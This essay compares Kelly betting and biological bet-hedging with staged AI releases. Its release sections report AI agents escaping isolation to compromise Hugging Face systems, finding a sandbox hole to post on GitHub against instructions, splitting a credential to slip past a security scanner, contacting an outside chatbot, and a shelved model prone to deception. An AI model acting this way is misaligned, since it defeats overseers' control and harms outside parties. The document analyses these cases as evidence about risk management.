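The last column compares each row with the one above it. The gambler's first step away from the growth-maximising bet gives up less than a tenth of the growth and removes more than a quarter of the standard deviation. Each later step gives up more growth and removes slightly less standard deviation. Dinis and colleagues find that, with any number of horses, a small first step away from that bet reduces the standard deviation with almost no loss of growth, because growth hardly changes near its peak while the standard deviation falls quickly.

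At the other end of the curve, the growth given up for each one-point cut in standard deviation approaches half a point in this example. A gambler willing to give up more than that should stop taking risks altogether. Dinis and colleagues compare this sudden switch to a phase transition, like water freezing. They also prove that growth at fair odds requires a minimum amount of volatility. In the two-horse race, the standard deviation must be at least twice the growth rate.

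For a coin that wins 75 percent of the time at even money, Hakobyan and Lototsky choose the stake that maximises growth minus variance. This lowers the stake from 50 percent of wealth, the Kelly stake, to 20 percent. Growth per toss falls from 0.13 to 0.08, and its variance falls from 0.22 to 0.03. Subtracting variance adds a deliberate penalty for volatility, on top of the harm that variance does to compounding. They also prove that a gambler can justify any fractional Kelly stake by choosing a suitable cap on variance. The choice of fraction therefore depends on how much volatility the gambler will tolerate, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

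Someone who mainly fears ruin would want to know whether reducing volatility is a good way to avoid it. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* lists the two risks separately, matching extinction in biology with bankruptcy in finance, and variance in a population's growth rate with volatility. Cavallero compared them in a three-horse race, first penalising the standard deviation of growth and then limiting the chance of extinction with a condition from Busseti and colleagues. The two methods produced almost the same curve of growth against volatility.

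That is fairly good evidence that a gambler choosing among already efficient strategies can use volatility as a stand-in for the risk of ruin. But it comes from one small example, and the extinction risks matched only when Cavallero set slightly different floors for the two methods, a difference he does not fully explain. Volatility also fails as a stand-in when a strategy leads to steady decline, as when a butterfly lays every egg in the poor habitat.

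### When the odds are wrong

All these calculations assume that the player knows the odds. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) gives an example of an investor who gets them wrong. A stock is equally likely to rise by half or fall by a third each round, and a safe bond pays 5 percent. The best share to hold in the stock is 20 percent, but an investor who wrongly believes that the stock will either triple or fall to a third of its price holds 46 percent. By the formula for log growth, that mistake lowers growth from 5.2 to 4.7 percent a round, which is less than the 4.9 percent from holding only the bond.

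Staking too much and staking too little both reduce growth, so the two errors do not cancel out. In continuous time, a player who stakes c times the right amount gets 1 − (c − 1)² of the maximum growth. Someone whose stake is 50 percent too high half the time and 50 percent too low the other half is right on average, but still loses a quarter of the growth. Staking half the right amount also loses a quarter of the growth, while staking double loses all of it. The player who stakes too much is also much more likely to hit a floor.

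Thorp acted on this in 1994, when he helped test a sports-betting system with $50,000 of his own money. The estimates of the system's advantage were deliberately low because over-betting costs much more than under-betting. After 101 days, the test had made a profit of $123,000, though Thorp thought part of it might be luck.

How far to cut the stake depends on how good the estimates are. Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, a paper on how to design trading systems, puts the best share of the Kelly bet at

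s² / (s² + τ²)

Here s² is the variance of the true advantage from one opportunity to another, and τ² is the variance of the errors in estimating it. If the two variances are equal, the best share is one half, and a player who stakes the full Kelly amount on each estimate can expect no growth. This is a reason for half Kelly even without a floor or a fear of volatility, because someone who wants only the fastest long-run growth should also stake less when the odds are uncertain.

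The errors may also tend towards too much risk. Hakobyan and Lototsky cite work showing that, when log returns are normally distributed, an investor who puts estimates straight into the Kelly formula will stake too much on average. The remedy they cite is to pull each estimate of a risky return towards the safe rate before using it, which has the same effect as fractional Kelly. A developer that releases whichever model does best in its own tests has a similar reason for caution, because that model's test results are often better than its real performance.

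Staking less corrects for noisy measurements but not for events missing from the record. Li discusses Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that the farmer feeds every morning for a hundred days and kills on the next. The chicken had plenty of consistent data, all of it from ordinary days. Li proves that no one can tell from past data how much more often a rare condition will occur in future than it has so far, so a trader has to assume a limit on that increase and check how much the results depend on it. Similarly, a developer whose models have never caused a catastrophe can learn little from years of steady results about the chance of a kind of failure it has not yet seen.

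## Does bet-hedging research show that the least volatile strategy wins?

Bet-hedging research mostly does not show that the least volatile strategy wins. Tal and Tran wanted bet-hedging theory to account for volatility because a population can go extinct along the way, and they argued for "extensive departures from the standard approach". But in the contests they analysed, the strategy with the highest log growth was still best as long as extinction was unlikely. Other biologists have found that extra steadiness helps some populations and makes others die out sooner.

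### A contest between two lineages

In Tal and Tran's model, each generation lives in one of two environments, which chance picks afresh every time. A lineage produces two types of offspring, each suited to one environment, and its strategy is the share of offspring that are the first type. In one of their examples, the types multiply by these factors:

| Environment | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
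| First (59.4% of generations) | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Second (40.6% of generations) | 0.1 | 1.8 |

A lineage with 60 percent of the first type multiplies by 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.88 in the first environment and by 0.78 in the second.

Two lineages with different strategies live through the same sequence of environments, and the larger one after a set number of generations wins. If only one has fallen to an extinction threshold by then, the other wins, and if both have, neither wins. A lineage's payoff is therefore its chance of outgrowing a surviving rival plus its chance of outliving a rival that dies out.

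Tal and Tran looked for a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither lineage could gain by switching alone. If both lineages use the same strategy at equilibrium, that strategy is a plausible end point for evolution, because no newcomer would do better against it.

The lineages' starting sizes are random, so that tiny leads have little effect on who wins. Without this randomness, a lineage with 61 percent of the first type would beat one with 60 percent in 59.4 percent of one-generation contests, but only by about 1.5 percent, and it would lose the rest by a slightly larger margin.

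In contests without an extinction threshold, no challenger can beat a log-growth lineage more than half the time if each starting size is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. To prove this, let R be the factor by which the challenger outgrows the log-growth lineage. If R is below 1, the challenger's chance of ending up larger is R/2. If R is above 1, that chance is 1 − 1/(2R), which is less than R/2. The challenger's overall chance of winning is therefore at most half the average value of R. Tal and Tran show that this average is never more than 1, however long the contest lasts, so the challenger's chance of winning is at most one half.

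The same result provably holds for a race in which the first lineage to reach a target size wins. But against a weaker rival, the strategy most likely to win depends on the rival and the length of the contest, and it may not be the log-growth strategy.

Tal and Tran used simulations to study contests with an extinction threshold. At low thresholds, where few lineages died out, the equilibrium stayed at the log-growth strategy. At higher thresholds, it could move, disappear or split into several. In one contest of 60 generations, the shared equilibrium moved away from the log-growth strategy, and two other equilibria appeared in which the lineages used different strategies. They leave a precise account of high thresholds to future work. The simulations are a reason to doubt the log-growth strategy when extinction is likely, but they do not show that the least volatile strategy should replace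 it.

### What perfect steadiness costs

Tal and Tran also work out the strategy with no volatility at all. They call it the "Dutch book" solution, after a set of bets that guarantees the same profit whatever happens. The lineage chooses the share f at which it grows equally fast in both environments:

3.0f + 0.2(1 − f) = 0.1f + 1.8(1 − f)

This gives f = 0.356, and the lineage multiplies by 1.196 every generation. The table compares this choice with others. The last column is the chance of ever falling below half the starting size.

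| Share of first type | Factor in first environment | Factor in second environment | Long-run growth | Ever below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 0.10 | −24.6% | certain |
| 60% (highest log growth) | 1.88 | 0.78 | 31.5% | about 8% |
| 47% | 1.52 | 1.00 | 28.1% | 0 |
| 35.6% (no volatility) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 19.6% | 0 |

Growing at 31.5 percent per generation, the log-growth lineage is typically about 240 times its original size after 20 generations. The perfectly steady lineage, growing at 19.6 percent, is 36 times its original size. If both start at the same size and there is no extinction threshold, the steady lineage is larger in 41 percent of cases after one generation, 14 percent after 20, and about 1 percent after 100.

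The steady lineage never shrinks, but it could achieve this while growing much faster. Tal and Tran prove that a lineage cannot go extinct in their model if it grows in both environments. In this example, any share between about 29 and 47 percent meets that condition. Lowering the share from 60 to 47 percent reduces growth by 3.4 percentage points a generation and eliminates the risk of extinction. Lowering it further to 35.6 percent reduces growth by another 8.5 points without making the lineage any safer.

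The extra loss arises because minimising variance also rules out unusually good generations, which don't threaten a population's survival. Tal and Tran make a related criticism of a 2005 model by Wolf and colleagues, which directly minimises the variance of growth to make extinction through a run of bad luck less likely. They argue that this inevitably sacrifices growth, which is vital to evolutionary success.

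Tal and Tran also reject methods that require choosing a time horizon and an acceptable level of risk, because any such choice would be arbitrary for evolution. The objection is weaker for a developer, whose managers, lenders and regulators can set both.

### Several kinds of safety

Reducing volatility further is worth more when no strategy can avoid losses. For example, a cabbage butterfly's lineage will shrink in some years whatever mix of habitats she chooses.

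Okabe and Yoshimura asked which mix gives a lineage the lowest chance of being very small after a long time. That chance depends mainly on m/s, where m is mean log growth per generation and s is its standard deviation, and the safest mix has the highest ratio.

This measure does not count a lineage that falls to the threshold and later recovers. If reaching the threshold even once means extinction, the ruin formula applies instead, and it depends on m/s². The two measures favour different mixes:

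| Aim | Share of eggs in rich habitat | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | 100% | −50% |
| Highest log growth | 62% | 45% |
| Lowest chance of being small after a long time | 41% | 36% |
| Lowest chance of ever falling to a floor | about 27% | 21% |
| Lowest volatility | 0% | −30% |

By either measure of survival, the safest mix is steadier than the one with the highest log growth, but its growth is 9 or 24 percentage points lower, depending on the measure. It is still much less steady than the steadiest choice, under which the lineage shrinks every year.

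Okabe and Yoshimura get a different answer for a gambler who has a 60 percent chance of winning each even-money bet. The Kelly criterion gives a stake of 20 percent of current wealth, but the best stake under their survival measure is zero. The gambler can avoid losses by not betting, because unstaked money keeps its value, whereas the butterfly loses some eggs wherever it lays them. A developer that delays its releases is like the gambler if its business holds steady while it waits, but more like the butterfly if its users leave for other products.

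Field evidence cannot yet show which of these aims natural selection follows. Okabe and Yoshimura say that data on real organisms are not comprehensive enough to distinguish between the theories, although some studies broadly agree with maximising log growth. Tal and Tran add that even confirming a case of bet-hedging in the wild is hard, because varied behaviour may come from genetic differences between individuals rather than from identical genomes that randomise, as the theory requires.

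### When every strategy is losing

A population that shrinks in the long run can survive longer if it is more volatile. Okabe and colleagues found this while testing how well the geometric mean predicts survival. Their simulated populations began with 100 individuals and changed only by whole numbers, so they could reach zero. In each generation, the program randomly picked a good or bad year, then gave each individual a random number of offspring based on that year's average.

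They used two rules for the number of offspring. One was the Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts. The other allowed each individual none, one or two offspring, with a 30 percent chance of none in any year. Survival rates differed between the two, even with the same average growth in good and bad years. A developer's average results might likewise be a poor guide to its chance of failure, if that chance depends on how often individual releases fail completely.

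In some comparisons, the geometric mean was a good guide. When Okabe and colleagues kept the arithmetic mean at 1.005 and made the years more variable, the geometric mean fell and so did survival. But when they kept the geometric mean fixed below 1, survival increased with variability. The clearest test compared three populations in which good and bad years were equally likely, with 10,000 runs for each:

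| Factor in good years | Factor in bad years | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.85 |

From about the fifteenth generation, the most variable population was the most likely to still be alive. After 18 generations, a typical population in any of the three groups would have about one individual left. In the steadiest group, even 18 good years in a row would leave fewer than two individuals on average. In the most variable group, a population with 12 good years out of 18 would have about 14 individuals, and roughly one in eight populations gets at least 12 good years.

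The effect of volatility reverses because the typical outcome is now below the threshold. Wider swings lift some outcomes above it, whereas in a population that usually grows, they push some outcomes down into extinction. When the ratio m/s is negative, a larger s moves it closer to zero.

The extra survival is temporary, because all three groups eventually die out. The comparison also changes more than volatility, because with the geometric mean fixed, more variable years have a higher arithmetic mean, here 0.85 instead of 0.775. Extra volatility therefore doesn't always help a shrinking population, since some kinds would also lower its average growth.

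Which strategy does best can also change over time. Okabe and colleagues returned to the plants that specialise in wet or dry years and treated their relative success as actual growth factors, which made every population shrink. An equal mix of the two specialists survived best for the first 30 generations. After 40, the specialist with growth factors of 1 and 0.6 was ahead, though it has a lower geometric mean than the mix and much more variable results. Its lead was so small that confirming it took a million runs, and at least 98 percent of the populations had died out by generation 40, so the reversal is weak evidence for choosing one strategy over another.

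A similar pattern appears when types compete. *Navigating Uncertainty* (Calvo, Muñoz and Galla, 2024) studies a single mutant in an established population of fixed size, where the environment switches between two states. A mutant with a higher average payoff than the residents usually improved its chance of taking over by reducing its variance, even if this lowered its average somewhat. A mutant with a lower average payoff could sometimes do better by specialising in one environment and accepting more variance. This worked best when the environment changed slowly, because the mutant could take over during one long good spell.

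Calvo and colleagues also found that greater variance can help a mutant when conditions change quickly and the environment that suits it is the more common one, while lower variance can help when that environment is rare. But they vary payoffs, which their model converts into reproduction nonlinearly, so lower variance in payoffs doesn't always mean lower variance in growth.

A developer that expects to go out of business may have a similar incentive to risk a bold release, because success might save it and failure would leave it no worse off. That may be rational for its owners, but a failed release would still harm users and the public.

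### Winning first and dying out later

A strategy that hedges reproduces less in ordinary generations and does better only in bad ones, so a rival that doesn't hedge may win before a bad generation comes. Surviving a contest that ends that early is a poor test of safety.

Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, found that bet-hedging can be harmful in small populations and helpful in larger ones, even where the geometric mean predicts it will always help. They found this reversal using published data on an annual poppy and on *Salmonella* bacteria. Okabe and colleagues put the turning point in that work at about 100 individuals when the geometric means of the two types differ by about 0.01.

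A likely reason is that one type or the other dies out by chance sooner in a small population. If one generation in ten is bad, a contest lasting five generations has a 59 percent chance of including no bad ones. Over 50 generations, that chance is about half a percent.

*Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* reports nearly the opposite, that safer strategies win when populations start small. The two results probably differ because small size brings the whole population closer to extinction, which favours safety, but also makes contests between types shorter and more random, which can favour a rival with a higher short-term average. A small company could face both pressures if it has little money to absorb a loss and little time before a competitor takes its customers.

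Libby and Ratcliff (2019), in *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging*, describe a case in which the winning strategy later leads to its own population's extinction. They simulated bacteria of two types, A and B. Each time step had a 10 percent chance of a disaster that killed every cell of one type. A tenth of the cells also died at random in each step, and the survivors then multiplied until the population was back to 1,000. Each new cell had a fixed chance of being the opposite type from its parent. A strain that switches type often nearly always has some cells of each, so a single disaster is unlikely to destroy it, whereas a strain that seldom switches may be entirely type A when a disaster strikes that type.

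On their own, strains with a switching chance of 10 percent or more rarely died out in 100,000 time steps, while those with a chance of 2.5 percent or less always did. Frequent switching became a disadvantage when two strains shared the same limited space and disasters came in long series, with a 99 percent chance that each one struck the same type as the last. A strain that switched 1 percent of the time then beat one that switched at every division in more than 99 percent of contests. The frequent switcher kept producing cells of the type that the next disaster would kill, and the slow switcher filled the space they left.

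But the slow switcher was vulnerable to a change in which type the disasters struck. It usually won its contests at least ten times sooner than such a change would have destroyed it. Libby and Ratcliff then let switching rates evolve in 1,000 simulated populations. Under long series of similar disasters, the average rate settled at about 1 percent, and every population later died out. When each disaster was equally likely to strike either type, rates evolved to nearly 100 percent, and all but six populations survived.

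This limits what we can infer about safety from an equilibrium. In Tal and Tran's contest, the lineage that is ahead at the end wins, even if its strategy would destroy it soon afterwards. Their environments are also independent from one generation to the next, and Libby and Ratcliff found that competition and survival favoured the same strategy when the chance of a disaster did not depend on past conditions. If disasters come in long series, the strategy that beats its rivals may be much less safe than the one that would last longest alone, and AI developers in a race could have the same problem.

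Separate populations can prevent this outcome. Libby and Ratcliff linked two or more populations of slow switchers that had disasters independently, and gave each cell a 1 in 100,000 chance of moving between them in each step. A single population of the same strain always died out, but the linked group survived because migrants from a surviving population could refill an empty one.

### When extra steadiness is worth its cost

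The case for going beyond log growth is strongest when an ordinary run of bad results could reach the floor. In Tal and Tran's example, the log-growth lineage has about an 8 percent chance of ever falling below half its starting size, but less than one chance in 2,000 of falling below a tenth. If extinction happens at half the starting size, giving up 3.4 percentage points of growth to remove the risk may be worthwhile. If it happens at a tenth, giving up that much growth is hard to justify unless extinction would be far worse than slow growth. The steadier strategy also has to keep growing, or it will reach the floor anyway.

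Safety is also worth more when growth soon reaches a limit. *Bet-hedging against Demographic Fluctuations* (Xue and Leibler, 2018) models a species that lives in separate patches, each with room for 100 individuals. A single migrant founds each new colony, so the colony can fail through bad luck even if the environment never changes. One type has a birth rate of 2 and a death rate of 1, which gives a net growth rate of 1, but a colony founded by one individual has a 1/2 chance of dying out early. The other type has a birth rate of 0.5 and a death rate of 0.1, so its net growth rate is only 0.4, but its chance of dying out early is 1/5.

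When individuals seldom migrate, most occupied patches are full, so faster growth inside them adds little, and the hardier type spreads faster because more of its new colonies survive. When individuals migrate often, patches are rarely full and the faster-growing type does better. Between these extremes, Xue and Leibler find that a mix of the two is best. A developer that already serves most of its possible users may be closer to the first situation, since it has little to gain from growing faster but could lose a great deal from a failed launch.

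These arguments concern losses that accumulate. Okabe and Yoshimura point out that extinction is certain in the long run if every generation carries a fixed chance of an event that destroys the whole population. With a 1 percent chance each generation, only about 37 percent of populations would last 100 generations, even if their growth were otherwise perfectly steady. Keeping part of the population out of the event's reach would improve those odds.

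## What does a staged AI release change about risk?

A staged release exposes only a minority of users to a new model's faults while the developer learns how it behaves. It also gives the developer chances to stop the rollout, makes most people wait for any improvement, and gives the model to an unusual group of users first. Only the first of these four effects is much like making a smaller bet, so bet-hedging theory covers only part of what staging does.

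### The stages in use in 2026

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months. It started with the smallest because it feared people would misuse the largest. Developers now mostly stage a release by gradually expanding who can use the model and what the model can access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next phase only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

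During research, OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and monitors all their output. It does not yet trust alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm by itself. The model may not have finished its safety training, and some experiments run models at a larger scale than the public ordinarily does. In one, OpenAI set 10,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

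Employees then start to use the model in their ordinary work. It can now reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, monitoring, and classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's behaviour, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work.

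External deployment can begin with selected partners before the public gets access. OpenAI runs more safety tests beforehand, publishes the results, and has outsiders test its most capable models. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse, including patterns across several accounts. Selected access isn't always temporary. OpenAI also has programmes that give vetted cyber defenders and life scientists abilities it withholds from other users.

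### Who decided to hold back

A restricted release is evidence of a developer's caution only if the developer chose the restriction. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic chose one in April 2026, when it limited Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to a hand-picked group of technology and cybersecurity companies.

On 12 June the US government issued an export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only days earlier. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. About two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) put the expected number of organisations at more than 100. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access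 for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cleared that return but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On 1 July, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department would lift the controls on both models.

In late June, the government was allowing Mythos 5 back in stages after Anthropic had already released it. Someone who saw only the access list might have mistaken this for a cautious launch.

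GPT-5.6 Sol is a mixed case. On 26 June OpenAI limited the model to about 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) says that the administration asked for the restriction, and that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. But OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, that the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. Without the administration's request, OpenAI might still have started with a small group, though probably a different one.

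OpenAI made its other decisions that summer under its own rules. On 20 July it disclosed that it had paused employees' access to a model that can work alone for long periods, after failures in internal use. It had restored limited access several weeks before the disclosure. On 7 August it slowed work on another model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the "critical" rating, which means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By late September OpenAI had released one version, GPT-6 Astra.

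Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, never got past testing. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it on 28 September. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond its instructions to complete a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision was OpenAI's own, but outside pressure may have played a part. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that AI executives were due to meet the president the next day.

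Jackson approves of the decision but argues that governments should make such decisions, because companies have strong financial reasons to release and a careful company's rivals may not hold back. The June order against Anthropic is a reason to doubt that governments would judge the risk better. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and told reporters that he found no dangers beyond those of other publicly available models.

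Even the decisions OpenAI made alone are weak evidence that it dislikes variance. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. They must hold back a model with certain dangerous abilities until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of harm, but the framework does not require them to prefer steadier results.

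*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes two official definitions of risk. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Variance is closer to the ISO 31000 definition, since an unusually good result also raises it. A company that shelves a deceptive model is reducing risk as Guide 51 defines it.

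### Smaller exposure

Let X be the total gain or loss if every user gets the new model. If only a share s of users gets it, and those users are typical of the rest, then

expected result = s × E[X]

standard deviation = s × SD[X]

Suppose a new model has an 80 percent chance of being an improvement and a 20 percent chance of having a serious fault. Over 10 months in service, it would bring a total gain of 10 units if it is good and a total loss of 30 if it is faulty. A full release has an expected gain of 2 units and a standard deviation of 16. If only 10 percent of users ever get the model, the expected gain is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1.6.

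The chance of a loss is still 20 percent, because the developer has made the same gamble with a smaller stake. If results compound, the smaller stake can reduce the risk of ruin, as in fractional Kelly betting.

But some harms don't shrink with the number of users, because a model can cause them without having any. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told the agents to target the company. According to 日本時事新聞, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

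*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, had warned of such risks a year and a half earlier. METR pointed out that a model in internal use could sabotage research or copy its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the company. Tests that a developer runs just before release come too late to prevent this. OpenAI partly accepts the point in its framework, which requires safeguards during the development of any model with "critical" abilities, whether or not the company plans to release it.

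Other harms can come from a single user. Suppose one user in a million would use the new model to cause a disaster. Among 100 million users, somebody almost certainly would. If the developer releases the model to a random 1 percent of them, it still reaches a million people, and the chance that at least one would cause the disaster is 63 percent. Cutting the number of users by 99 percent therefore cuts the chance of disaster by little more than a third. To reduce that chance to about 1 percent, the developer would have to limit the release to 10,000 users.

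### The option to stop

A gambler who makes a small bet must wait for the result, but a developer can withdraw a model once a fault appears. In the example above, suppose that gains and losses build up evenly over the 10 months, and that one month of use is enough to show whether the model is faulty. The developer could then choose between four policies:

| Policy | Result if good (80%) | Result if faulty (20%) | Expected result | Standard deviation |
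|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets it, no withdrawal | +10 | −30 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 10% of users get it, no withdrawal | +1 | −3 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Everyone gets it, withdrawal after a month if faulty | +10 | −3 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| 10% get it for a month, then everyone or no one | +9.1 | −0.3 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

A staged release starts with a smaller bet, which lowers both the expected gain and the standard deviation. The option to stop raises the expected gain because it prevents most of the losses without reducing the gains.

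The fourth policy does better than the second whether the model is good or faulty. Its results vary more, with a standard deviation of 3.8 compared with 1.6, only because it lets a good model reach everyone. A developer that wanted the lowest volatility would therefore make the mistake of choosing the second policy over the fourth.

Most of the benefit in this example comes from willingness to withdraw the model. Starting small slightly lowers the expected result, from 7.4 to 7.2 units, because a full release has an expected gain of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 units in the first month. If a faulty model caused a loss of more than 4 units a month, a full release would have an expected loss in the first month, and starting small would be better on average. A developer that could not survive a loss of 3 units might start small even when a full release is better on average.

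The option is worth less if the first stage misses faults. If it misses one faulty model in four and nobody withdraws that model later, the expected result of the fourth policy falls from 7.2 to 5.9, and its worst possible loss rises from 0.3 to 27.3. Nearly all the danger then comes from models that pass the first stage.

OpenAI's experience with its long-running model shows what a trial can add to tests. Researchers had asked the model to complete a contest task, training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and to report the results only on the company's messaging system. The contest instructions said to post entries publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when their isolation blocked them from posting there, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in it and posted. In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login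 credential, so it split the credential into pieces and rejoined them later.

OpenAI used these failures to write new tests and to train the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This evidence is limited because OpenAI tested on a small set of known cases that had also informed the safeguards. Still, the pause let the company repair the model and try again instead of having to either continue or give up, a benefit the table leaves out.

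Stopping does not undo what has already happened. OpenAI soon closed the public post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own record-setting entries. Nobody was hurt in that case, but a stolen database or a weapon design would be just as hard to take back.

A quick off switch also depends on someone using it. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to check three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

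Some releases cannot be reversed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download and which had more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers who intend to publish weights should offer partial access first, which would let them learn about the model while they can still withdraw it.

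### Delayed benefits

In the example, starting small means that a good model reaches 90 percent of users a month late, which loses 0.9 units of gain. This loss also makes the policy look steadier than it should. Compared with releasing to everyone and withdrawing if necessary, starting small narrows the gap between the good and bad results by 3.6 units, but a quarter of that comes from that lost gain.

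Delaying a release doesn't always reduce its total benefit. If the model will be used for 10 months whenever it starts, a month's delay only postpones the benefit. But if a better model will replace it on a fixed date, a month of benefit is lost. AI developers are often closer to the second situation, because they replace their models so quickly.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company intended to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and it estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Making the earlier stages safer takes this extra time and computing power, and a developer would need some of it even if it then released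 a model to everyone at once.

Holding back a model can also drive users to competitors. Jackson notes that after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Such promises are easy to make, and Jackson doesn't say how many users actually left.

People outside the company may also lose by waiting. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at helping people find and fix security flaws than at carrying out attacks. If so, restricting it to 20 customers kept it from some attackers but also left many defenders without it. The net effect on safety depends on whether attackers or defenders would have made more use of the model in those weeks, and OpenAI's statement doesn't show which.

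### A change in who the users are

The first users of an AI model are usually employees, business partners or vetted experts, who differ from the public in ways that can make a trial look safer or more dangerous than the full release will be. A phone app's developer can avoid this problem by sending an update to a random 1 percent of users, who resemble the other 99 percent.

Internal use involves far fewer people than public use, but it is a poor guide to the risks of public use. Employees may notice and report faults that most customers would miss. But they also give the model access to source code and internal systems, so a fault could do more damage per user inside the company than outside it. 日本時事新聞 writes that OpenAI pays particular attention during internal use to models sending confidential data out of the company.

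Vetted users may also get a different product. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifts some of its safeguards for approved cyber defenders. A trial among those defenders could show what the model can do, but would provide little evidence of whether the safeguards on Fable 5 work.

Developers learn least about deliberate misuse from a trial with trusted partners. If one in 1,000 members of the public would try to get the model to help with a crime, but none of the partners would, a trial with those partners could run for years without a single attempt. In its account of external deployment, OpenAI treats such users as a new problem that comes with wider access. Developers can pay testers to imitate such users, but the testers may not think of everything that millions of people will try.

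Choosing the users can still do more for safety than limiting their number. In the earlier example, one user in a million would cause a disaster, so a release to a million random people had a 63 percent chance of including at least one such person. If vetting cut the proportion to one in 100 million, that chance would fall to about 1 percent. The risk would be the same as in a release to 10,000 random people, but 100 times as many people would have the model.

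### Stakes, mixtures and seeds

Neither biologists nor AI developers seem to have matched these release choices to forms of bet-hedging, so the comparisons below are inferences, and each holds only partly.

A partial release is like a smaller bet, as long as harm is proportional to the number of users. But a developer learns less from a small release than from a large one, especially about rare faults, while a gambler learns as much about a coin from a small bet as from a large one. A gambler also loses only their own money, whereas in the Hugging Face incident, part of the loss fell on a company that had not agreed to the test.

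Keeping several different models in service resembles diversified bet-hedging, but products with different names may be much the same underneath. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, and a single government order took both offline. According to Jackson, OpenAI also plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Counting products can therefore overstate how diverse the deployed models are, and evidence is needed to tell whether their faults coincide.

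Diversification can increase the risk of ruin if a single model is enough to cause it. If two AI models each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that closes the company, running both raises the total chance to almost 2 percent. In a plant lineage, a drought that kills the wet-year type leaves the dry-year type alive to continue the lineage, but here one model's failure closes the company even if the other model works safely.

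An older model resembles a dormant seed because the developer can return to it when the new one fails, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The seeds a plant holds back produce nothing in good years, but a developer can store a complete copy of the old model and still give every user the new one. However, the developer may not have enough spare computing capacity to run the old model for everybody at short notice.

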